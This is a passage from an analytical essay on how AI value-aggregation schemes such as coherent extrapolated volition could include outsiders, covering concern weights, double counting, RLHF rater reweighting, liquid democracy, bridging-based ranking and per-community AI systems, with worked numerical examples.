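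Hostility can pass along chains of relationships too. *Towards Network Games with Social Preferences* (Kuznetsov and Schmid, 2010) extended earlier work on altruistic and malicious players to arbitrary relationships, recorded in a "social range matrix". Suppose B weights C at −0.2, and C weights her daughter, E, at 0.5. If only A and B are members, C's total weight is −0.29 and E's is −0.14. Nobody dislikes E, but the AI gains by hurting her because that would make C suffer, so E would be safer if nobody loved her and her weight were zero.

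If all five were members, C's weight would be 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 and E's would be 1 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 1.36. C's standing would outweigh B's hatred, though several people who felt as B does could together cancel it.

The model also assumes that B wants for C whatever C wants, which is often false. Suppose C is B's elderly father, who wants to stay in his flat. Moving to a care home would be a loss of 10 for him, but B sincerely believes it would be a gain of 10. With B's weight of 0.2, the move raises B's satisfaction by 2 directly and the two members' total by 2.86, so the AI moves him. If he were a member too, the total would change by 2.86 − 10 = −7.14, and he would stay at home. The problem would be worse if B cared about him more. At a weight of 0.8, B's wish would raise the total by 11.4, which is more than his loss of 10, so the AI would move him even if he were a member.

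Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, describes a milder case, which he calls the Cherry Pie Problem. If you love cherry pie and plan a party for someone who loathes it, asking what you would want in their place leads you to serve the wrong dessert. You can correct for this by imagining that you have their tastes, but finding out what they like would be simpler. He adds that there may be no fact about what you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle, so it seems better to study what such dogs enjoy. Similarly, a machine that relied on members' concern for hens would need members who tried to learn what hens enjoy, rather than members who imagined themselves as hens.

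### A little concern for everybody

Many people care slightly about everyone, even strangers with whom they share no chain of friends. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* uses a local version of the model with no negative weights. It describes a mother who gives weight 1/2 to her partner and to each of her children, and 1/10,000 to each person outside the family. She cares just enough about strangers to sacrifice herself to save 10,000 of them.

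A weight that small can still determine which public policies a person supports. The primer imagines a country of ten million rich people, with ten million people abroad who are a hundred times poorer. If well-being is the logarithm of wealth, $100 is worth about a hundred times as much to a poor person as to a rich one. Suppose someone in the rich country gives everyone else's well-being the same weight relative to their own. They will refuse to give $100 to a poor stranger if that weight is below 1/100, but they will favor a law that takes $100 from every citizen and sends it to the poor as long as the weight is above about one in a billion. The law costs the voter no more than the private gift would, but it helps ten million people. A superintelligence acting for its members would be more like the law than the gift.

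In the local version, the concern of billions of members can also make standing almost irrelevant. The table assumes 8 billion members who each give their own interests a weight of one.

| Average weight that members put on a person | Total weight without standing | Total weight with standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 800,001 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 in a billion | −8 | −7 |

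The first row is probably the best case for indirect inclusion. If most members feel as the mother does about all of humanity, someone outside the scheme loses almost nothing. Indirect inclusion could work for animals too. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* repeats Arbital's hope that a few people with strong feelings would be enough to protect animals. If only 1% of the members weighted each hen at 1 in 1,000, a hen's total weight would be 80,000, about a tenth of a person's in the first row.

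The first row is comforting and the last is alarming because, in so large a group, other people's feelings about a person far outweigh that person's own interests. An average dislike of one part in a billion gives a person negative weight, whether or not they have standing. The average real attitude toward an unpopular minority could easily be positive or negative, and a news story might change it from one to the other.

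The global version can't describe the mother, because her weights on 8 billion people add up to 800,000 and the total has to stay below one. A person who cared equally about everyone would have to give each of them a weight of less than one in eight billion. So if people care about humanity in general, the model that passes concern along chains breaks down, though the chains are then hardly necessary for reaching strangers.

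Adding up people's concern may also produce kinder results than leaving them to act on it separately. In *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, Bergstrom (1970) pointed out that if A and B both care about C, a gift from A to C benefits B as well. C's income is then like a public good, such as a street light, and A and B may each wait for the other to pay. Bergstrom adapted the Lindahl equilibrium, in which people pay for a public good according to what it is worth to them. He showed that such an arrangement exists and leads to an efficient redistribution of income, even when many people care about one another. An AI that knew how much weight each person gives to everyone else could arrange this without bargaining. But Bergstrom assumes that no one wishes anyone else harm, which can't be guaranteed of the people whose values an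 AI aggregates.

Without such an arrangement, greater concern for others doesn't always reduce inequality. Renaud Bourlès, Yann Bramoullé and Eduardo Perez-Richet studied people who give money to poorer friends, and found in 2017 that adding links of concern to a network can make consumption more unequal. A helper who starts to care about someone new may have less to give to a poorer, longtime friend.

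### How far concern reaches in practice

In a study published in 2006, the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked students to picture a ranked list of the 100 people closest to them. They then measured how much money the students would give up so that the person at a given place on the list could have $75. The amount fell roughly as V/(1 + kN), where N is the person's place on the list, V is the amount for someone at zero distance, and k measures how steeply generosity drops.

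This curve falls fast at first and then flattens out. With k at 0.05, for illustration, the tenth person on the list gets two thirds of V and the hundredth gets a sixth. If the curve continued to the eight-billionth person, they would get about one 400-millionth of V, which is still above the level at which the primer's voter would support the aid law. That extrapolation is unreliable, since the curve comes from students' choices about 100 acquaintances. But the curve suggests that direct concern fades more slowly than concern that passes through friends, which shrinks by the same factor at every link.

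Species seems to make a sharper difference, at least among adults. In 2021, Matti Wilks and colleagues published two studies in which adults and children aged five to nine chose whether to save humans or animals. Almost all the adults saved one human over even the largest number of dogs or pigs offered. The children often saved several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. People who save the human may still give animals some weight, and most would presumably rather a dog lived if no human life were at stake. Still, much of the force of Moret's case for giving animals standing comes from their getting so little weight.

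People's concern also depends on what they see. Schwitzgebel retells a story from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who advised the brutal King Xuan. The king saw an ox on its way to slaughter, couldn't bear its frightened look, and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. Mengzi told him that if he could pity an ox, he could care for his people too. He urged the king to notice that distant cases resemble near ones and to extend his kindness to them. The philosopher Peter Singer similarly argues that anyone who would ruin expensive shoes to save a drowning child should spend as much to save a child far away.

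Schwitzgebel notes that charities' famine appeals in the 1980s relied on disturbing pictures of starving children, while more recent ones tend to show people who look like thriving neighbours. He takes this change as suggestive evidence that charities can succeed by building on people's concern for those close to them. He knows of no direct test of whether this works better than asking people to imagine themselves in a stranger's place.

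### Whether extrapolation would widen it

CEV would close some of these gaps because it would use people's extrapolated concern, not their present concern. An extrapolated member would know that the Sentinelese exist and what happens inside a hen shed, so anyone who has zero weight only because the members have never heard of them would probably get some weight. Better knowledge of C would also help with the care home, because B would learn how much her father would hate it.

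Consistency is harder to rely on, because it can also narrow people's concern. King Xuan spared the ox and condemned the sheep, and Mengzi expected him to resolve the conflict by caring about more beings. But the king would have been just as consistent if he had let both animals be killed. Mengzi also advised gentlemen to stay away from the kitchen so that the suffering of animals wouldn't affect them too much. Someone who accepted this advice might wish to be less compassionate, and a machine that made him more like the person he wished to be would then give animals' interests less weight.

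Yudkowsky's proposal also involves people growing up further, but the results from Wilks and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this would help animals. The adults in their studies cared less about dogs than the children did. The adults may have learned a local custom that better-informed people would drop, or they may have reached the view that most people reach after thinking about it, and the studies don't show which.

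Ishaan doubted that extrapolation would remove hostility. When someone in ChrisHallquist's thread brought up psychopaths, who make up perhaps 1% of the population, Ishaan asked why anyone would stop there. Plenty of ordinary people strongly desire revenge, and Ishaan wasn't very confident that extrapolation would dissolve that desire into something deeper. Ishaan found some comfort in the impression that more intelligent people tend to have values closer to Ishaan's own, though intelligent people may find it easier to notice such a similarity than to prove it means anything.

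In the same thread, Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, listed nine works that are pessimistic about whether people's values would converge and could name only one optimistic work, from 1994. Ishaan replied that some of the nine ask whether all rational agents must converge, not whether humans would. That distinction seems right, and it makes whether humans would converge a largely empirical question that nobody yet knows how to test. The interlocking argument requires only that the members' concern for each outsider be positive overall. This is a much weaker requirement than full convergence, but it has to hold for every outsider.

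### Counting popular people more than once

Even if extrapolation made everyone kinder, a machine that added up their concern would still favour those who attract the most of it. When all four people in the worked example are members, A has a weight of 1.43 and D, who has no friends, has a weight of 1. If both need the only available kidney, and it would do A 1 point of good and D 1.4, the machine gives it to A, even though D is no less ill and has the same formal standing.

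The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of sum in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for himself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. In his example, a city must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some non-swimmers favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the city counts their preference, each swimmer benefits from both his own preference and those of his admirers, which Dworkin called double counting. For much the same reason, he objected to counting external preferences based on racial contempt, since this makes one person's success depend on what others think of him.

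*A gentle primer on caring* shows that double counting can lead a whole family to agree to something that leaves them worse off in total. Two parents consider an expensive toy that would be worth 10 to their child and cost each of them 9. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves, but they don't care about each other. Each parent comes out ahead by 1 and the child by 10, so all three want the toy. Counting only each person's own interests, the total is a loss of 8. Their overall satisfaction adds up to +12 because the child's 10 is counted three times.

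The mistake can't happen if at least one person affected by the decision gives everyone equal weight, because that person wants the toy only if it raises the true total. Otherwise, according to the primer, a unanimous bargain can be bad only if at least two people personally lose. Decisions made by a machine acting for millions of members would meet that condition all the time.

A defender of the sum can reply that B's pleasure in A's recovery is a real benefit to B, who may sleep better because of it, and that ignoring it would undercount B. This seems fair for feelings that B actually has. But the reply doesn't cover a wish about a stranger whose fate B will never learn, and most of the concern in an extrapolated volition would be of that kind.

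The economist John Harsanyi at first wanted to remove only hostile preferences, such as sadism and envy, while keeping the people who held them in the moral community. He later came to favour leaving out all external preferences, including kind ones. In the 1980s, Goodin named the practice "laundering preferences" and defended it, arguing in part that people already censor some of their own wishes when they decide things in public. CEV does some similar laundering when it drops Fred's hatred of Steve because Fred himself disowns it.

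Full laundering sets every concern weight to zero. If all four people are members, the result is fair, because each of them counts exactly once. If only A and B are members, C's weight falls from 0.29 to 0, and the machine may take anything from C, as it already could from D. Like a scheme that collects only welfare preferences, laundering removes indirect inclusion. Someone who defends a narrow membership by saying that members can look after outsiders can't consistently support full laundering, because it removes the concern that would protect them.

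Harsanyi's earlier proposal is a compromise that would raise C from −0.29 to 0 if B disliked C and leave C at 0.29 if B were fond of C. But it leaves A ahead of D. A designer could instead ignore members' concern for one another and keep their concern for outsiders, so that A and B count once each, C counts 0.2 and D still counts for nothing. An outsider whom six members each cared about as much as B cares about C would then count 1.2, more than a member, unless the designer set a cap.

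The primer also suggests taxing people who harm others only for the part of the harm that their concern doesn't already cover. If B's weight on C is 0.2, B already feels a fifth of any harm to C, so the tax covers the other four fifths. B puts no weight on D, so the tax covers all of any harm to D. Applied to an AI, the same idea would raise each outsider's weight to one, regardless of who cared about them. The designers would have to know that D exists, find out how D's life is going, and count D's interests in full, which would mean giving D standing.

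## Designs that use social networks to widen inclusion

D counted for nothing because no chain of concern led to D. Besides showing who cares about whom, a map of people's ties can show whom a survey is likely to miss, whom people trust to decide for them, and which people usually agree. Designers have used all of this information.

### Correcting for connection

Well-connected people are easier to recruit as raters, so they tend to supply more than their share of the feedback. *Graph-Preference Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, warns that an AI trained on such feedback may learn the preferences of the best-connected groups. It proposes using information about the ties between raters to adjust how much each rater's feedback counts.

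The simplest correction weights each rating by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the feedback. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but gives 5% of the feedback. Its ratings each get a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and everyone else's get 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If 90% of the smaller group and 45% of the larger one prefer answer A, support for A is 47% in the raw ratings and 54% after weighting, so the correction changes which answer wins.

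Weighting also makes the result noisier. If 50 of 1,000 ratings carry a fifth of the weight, the average is about as reliable as one from 680 unweighted ratings. A careless rater in the small group distorts the average nearly five times as much as one in the large group. Weighting also cannot help a group that gives no feedback.

In experiments on simulated networks and on preference data for language models, *Graph-Preference Learning* matched the intended population's preferences more closely than standard training did and narrowed the performance gaps between language groups. But the developer must choose that population before calculating any weights. If the target is adults in the United States, a woman in Peru who speaks only Quechua has a weight of zero, and better statistics would only make the results fit that choice more closely. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*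 argues that developers can't avoid such choices and can only decide whether to make them consciously.

How much raters need to resemble the public depends on their role, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). It makes no difference if they only extend the developer's judgement to more cases, but if they have authority to decide how the AI behaves, leaving a group out is unfair to that group. Some people also think a minority should have some influence even when it is too small to earn a place by numbers. Exact reweighting won't provide that, because it gives a group that makes up 0.1% of the population only 0.1% of the weight.

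Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, corrected for demographics instead of social ties. They chose US adults as their target and started with 1,394 raters from an existing international dataset. An algorithm set up a lottery over possible panels of 145 raters. Each panel had to roughly match the US population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. The algorithm chose the lottery that gave the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance.

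The researchers trained one model on the ratings of a single panel drawn by the lottery and another on everyone's ratings, weighting each rater by their chance of selection. They compared both with a model trained on the unweighted ratings, using another AI model to judge the answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model did so 52.0% of the time.

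The difference between those two figures is puzzling, because Sana and colleagues prove that weighting raters this way gives the same training objective as averaging over every panel the lottery could produce. The panel may have done better partly through luck, since they trained on only one and their margins of error don't account for variation between panels. The panel was also less American than it sounds, with only 56 of its 145 members from the dataset's US group and 27 from the British one. The quotas applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of Black people without including any Black women.

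Few datasets record who the raters are, so *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) estimates from the ratings how many people hold each view, and designs the AI's answers to reflect those proportions. The method also limits how far a group can manipulate the result, and the limit depends on the group's size.

Collecting more ratings from a neglected group may not help it much either. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) doubled the priority its method gave a target group when choosing whose preferences to ask for. In one setting, predictions for that group got worse by about 0.1 percentage points in both the North American and the African data. In another, they improved by less than 0.05 points.

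### Finding people through their friends

Weighting survey responses can't add the views of people who were never surveyed, so some researchers use social ties to find them. Health researchers do this with groups such as sex workers and people who inject drugs. In respondent-driven sampling, researchers give the first few participants coupons to hand to others in their group. Those people come in, answer questions and get coupons of their own.

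The usual correction assumes that coupons are passed at random through the network until it no longer matters who had the first ones. Someone with 20 contacts would then be four times as likely to receive a coupon as someone with five, so her answers get a quarter as much weight. This works only if the network is connected, because coupons can't reach people who have no ties, even indirect ones, to the first participants.

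Gile and Handcock (2009), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, tested this recruitment method on simulated populations. They found that real studies probably run too few rounds of recruitment to remove the influence of the first participants, especially where people form tight clusters. The results are also inaccurate when people prefer to give their recruitment coupons to certain kinds of friend. *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) adds that weighting people by the inverse of their number of contacts is questionable in many circumstances. A trial on undergraduates was more encouraging because most of its margins of error contained the true value, though students who forward emails may not behave like drug users who pass on coupons.

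*New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017) takes nearly the opposite approach and seeks out the best-connected people. Friends tend to be alike, so someone with many friends resembles many people. In data from a Facebook app with over 1,000 users, these well-connected people represented everyone's preferences very well, and the work recommends using the network instead of random polling. But *Modeling Spread of Preferences in Social Networks for Sampling-based Preference Aggregation* (2017), which also used a Facebook app, kept only 844 of 1,006 people, dropping those who had answered too few questions or were outside the largest connected group. Popular people may well represent the people they are connected to, but data like this can't show whether they represent anyone else.

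Social ties can also help fill in missing answers. *Graph-Based Methods for Discrete Choice* (2022) adjusts its estimate of each person's preferences towards those of the people they are connected to. In simulations with 100 people and 20 items, one choice per person plus the network gave better estimates than 1,000 choices per person without it. This was a best case, because the simulations gave connected people similar preferences. The method would help include people who answer few questions and think much as their friends do. But it might wrongly assign the majority's views to someone who differs from those around them, such as a gay teenager in a conservative village.

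### Passing on a vote

In liquid democracy, each person either votes or gives their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on along with their own. A delegated vote keeps its full weight however many times it is passed on, whereas concern weights shrink at every link. Delegation helps people who have a vote but lack the time or knowledge to use it well, and someone who trusts nobody can still vote directly.

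Because delegated votes keep their full weight, they can pile up with one person. If one delegate in a group of 100 holds 30 votes and the other 70 are cast at random, that delegate gets his way more than 99.9% of the time. Germany's Pirate Party used delegation online, and Christoph Kling and colleagues reported in 2015 that its "super-voters" had a great deal of power in theory but often voted with the majority. That reflects well on those delegates, but they faced a fairly easy test because the party's members already agreed on a lot.

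Delegation can also make a group worse at answering factual questions. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to the same expert, who is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80%, even though everyone chose someone better informed than themselves.

A scheme could let members delegate their votes to a proxy for beings that have no vote. If 1% of 8 billion members chose a guardian for hens, the guardian would cast 80 million votes. The hens would still depend on members' concern for them, and the members who delegated would have no vote left on other issues unless the scheme let them delegate one issue at a time.

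### Rewarding agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking, a term from the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya, favours proposals that win support from people who usually disagree. The social network X uses a version of it to decide which user-written notes to display under misleading posts. Its algorithm splits each rating into several parts, including how generous the rater is, how well the note's slant suits the rater, and how helpful the note is apart from its slant. X displays a note only if the last part is high enough. A few hundred ratings from both political camps may therefore help a note more than ten thousand from one. The algorithm relies on a network of agreement among raters, which it infers from their past ratings.

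Polis, the survey tool behind Anthropic's public consultation, has a simpler measure that multiplies the groups' approval rates together. Suppose a Peruvian town uses this measure to choose a rule for its chatbot. The town has two political camps of 45 people each and ten people who speak mainly Quechua.

| Proposed rule | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Quechua speakers | Total in favour | Score if Quechua speakers count as part of camp 1 | Score if they are a separate group |
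|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise camp 1's party | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 5 of 10 | 59 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Answer only in Spanish | 36 of 45 | 36 of 45 | 0 of 10 | 72 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Answer in Quechua when asked | 27 of 45 | 27 of 45 | 10 of 10 | 64 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Bridging defeats the partisan rule however the software draws the groups, and the Quechua rule wins if the software recognises the Quechua speakers as a group. If it puts them in camp 1 instead, the Spanish-only rule wins, as it would in a simple count. Polis groups people by patterns in their votes and usually finds two to five groups, so it could easily miss a small minority, particularly one whose members vote on few statements.

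Recognition also gives those ten people a near-veto, because any rule that none of them approves scores zero. Ten people who wanted to hurt everyone else would have the same power.

Bridging is weakest when the larger groups are divided over justice for a minority. Abolishing slavery would have scored badly among American voters in 1850 because most white Southerners opposed it, and a compromise that kept slavery would have scored better. Enslaved people had no vote, so no software could have identified them as a group from the voting data.

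### Discounting support from people with close ties

Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen proposed in 2022 that voting and funding rules should discount support from people with close social ties. Agreement among friends is weaker evidence of broad support than agreement among strangers, and friends can collude more easily. One rule counts a tightly connected group as the square root of its size, so 64 close associates count as 8 people, while 9 strangers count as 9.

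Using social networks to widen inclusion can help or hurt a minority, depending on how everyone else is connected. For example, a group might have 16 people who want one thing and 100 who want another.

| How people are connected | Votes for the 16 | Votes for the 100 | Share for the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no discount | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| The 16 form one group, and so do the 100 | 4 | 10 | 29% |
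| The 16 form one group, and the 100 form 25 groups of four | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| The 16 are strangers, and the 100 form 25 groups of four | 16 | 50 | 24% |

The third row is probably the most realistic for a close-knit minority such as a religious community or an uncontacted tribe, and in that case the rule halves the group's influence. The rule gives the most influence to people with no social ties. Members could also gain votes by hiding their friendships, and people with few recorded ties would look independent even if they weren't.

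The rule works much better against copied minds. If a rich man's trillion copies counted as one tight group, they would have a million votes in total instead of a trillion. Their votes would increase as they lived apart and their ties weakened, which is roughly the gradual arrangement that seemed most reasonable for copies. A company could still try to design minds that shared its aims but had no visible connection with one another.

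### Keeping groups distinct

Designers can also give each group its own answer instead of looking for one that suits everybody. *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* (Sołoducha, 2022) proposes a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition" for self-driving cars and similar machines, with rules that are based on surveys and vary by culture. Sołoducha argues that many people would see a single moral code from a committee as an imposition and wouldn't trust machines that followed it.

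The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 39.61 million decisions about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Grouping the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were produced Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. People in the Eastern cluster were less inclined to favour the young over the old, and people in the Western cluster were harsher than people in the Southern cluster on pedestrians who broke traffic rules. Some preferences held across cultures, such as saving humans over animals and many lives over few.

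Despite its name, the proposal doesn't extrapolate in Yudkowsky's sense, because Sołoducha interprets extrapolation as a statistical exercise. The clusters may also partly reflect the design of the experiment's questions. When two critics, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, gave people the option to treat men and women equally, more than 97% chose it.

If cars follow the preferences of clusters, there must also be a rule for which cluster a car follows when it crosses a border. Sołoducha calls this the reference cluster problem and surveyed 34 students about it. They split almost evenly between following the driver's preferences and following those of local residents. When asked how local the rules should be, 47% chose the national level. Sołoducha concludes that manufacturers should build machines that can adapt to either preference unless the law requires otherwise.

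That would bring back Baum's problem with the fast car. If the car follows its driver's cluster, a tourist's car will value a local pedestrian's life by the standards of the tourist's culture, and the pedestrian will have no say. The local option seems clearly better for anyone outside the car, and 34 potential drivers are the wrong people to choose between the two options.

Countries with fewer than 100 respondents belong to no cluster. In the other countries, a minority's answers are averaged with everyone else's, so a Quechua speaker is assigned the preferences of most Peruvians who found the website. Smaller clusters would describe her better, but each would be based on fewer answers, and more people would be in groups too small to meet any minimum.

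### An AI system for each community

Some advocates of decentralised AI would give every community its own system, which would serve that community and negotiate with its neighbours' systems. Bigger groups would step in only when smaller ones couldn't settle something themselves. They think this makes the moral problem easier, because a community's system wouldn't have to work out what is good for the whole world. A related idea is Ben Goertzel's "coherent blended volition", a 2012 alternative to CEV in which people work out together how to combine their wishes, instead of having a machine predict what they would eventually want.

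A community system could represent a tribe or a language group far better than a global average does. It would serve a specific group, and a large majority elsewhere couldn't simply outvote it. But it would have to bargain, and the outcome would depend on its power and on what would happen if talks failed.

Sceptics expect competition to undermine such a world. A system that devotes fewer resources to its people can devote more to gaining influence, so over many rounds the least caring systems may win. Requiring every system to support some minimum number of people would do little to prevent this, because a ruthless system would support them with as few resources as it could. The sceptics think communities would need a shared agreement on what to protect and enough joint power to punish anyone who broke it. This seems right to me as a matter of incentives, but it brings back the boundary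 problem, because somebody has to decide whom the agreement covers.

People who belong to no community, such as hermits and those whose communities have expelled them, would have no system to represent them, and neither would wild fish. Nation states already have a similar problem, and the UN refugee agency counts more than four million stateless people. Someone who belongs to a church, a union and a city might have three systems representing her. Dissidents may be poorly represented even within a community, since a system that answers to a strict religious village may represent its elders and not a daughter who wants to leave.

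One fix is to create a default community for everyone who belongs to no other. Its system would have trouble identifying preferences that a hermit and a fish share, but it could at least rule out torturing either of them. The daughter needs a right to leave and somewhere that will accept her, and other communities would have to guarantee both.

### Whether the network decides who is a member

Reweighting, delegation and bridging don't add anyone to the population the developer has already picked. They change how much people in it count, or move votes between them. Social ties do determine who is included when researchers recruit through coupons that participants pass to people they know, or when each community has its own AI system, but isolated people are then the most likely to be left out.

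A designer could use social ties to widen membership by admitting anyone an existing member vouches for. Suppose A and B are the only members at first. If B vouches for C, C gets a full vote instead of a fraction of B's concern, and she can then vouch for her daughter, E. E gets a full vote too, because membership doesn't weaken with each link as concern does. One member's support is enough, so a hundred members who dislike C can't keep her out.

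The same rule would let the rich man vouch for his trillion copies. Requiring several vouchers from people with no ties to one another would make that harder, but it would also shut out people whose few friends all know each other. D, whom nobody knows, would still need a rule that doesn't depend on who people know.
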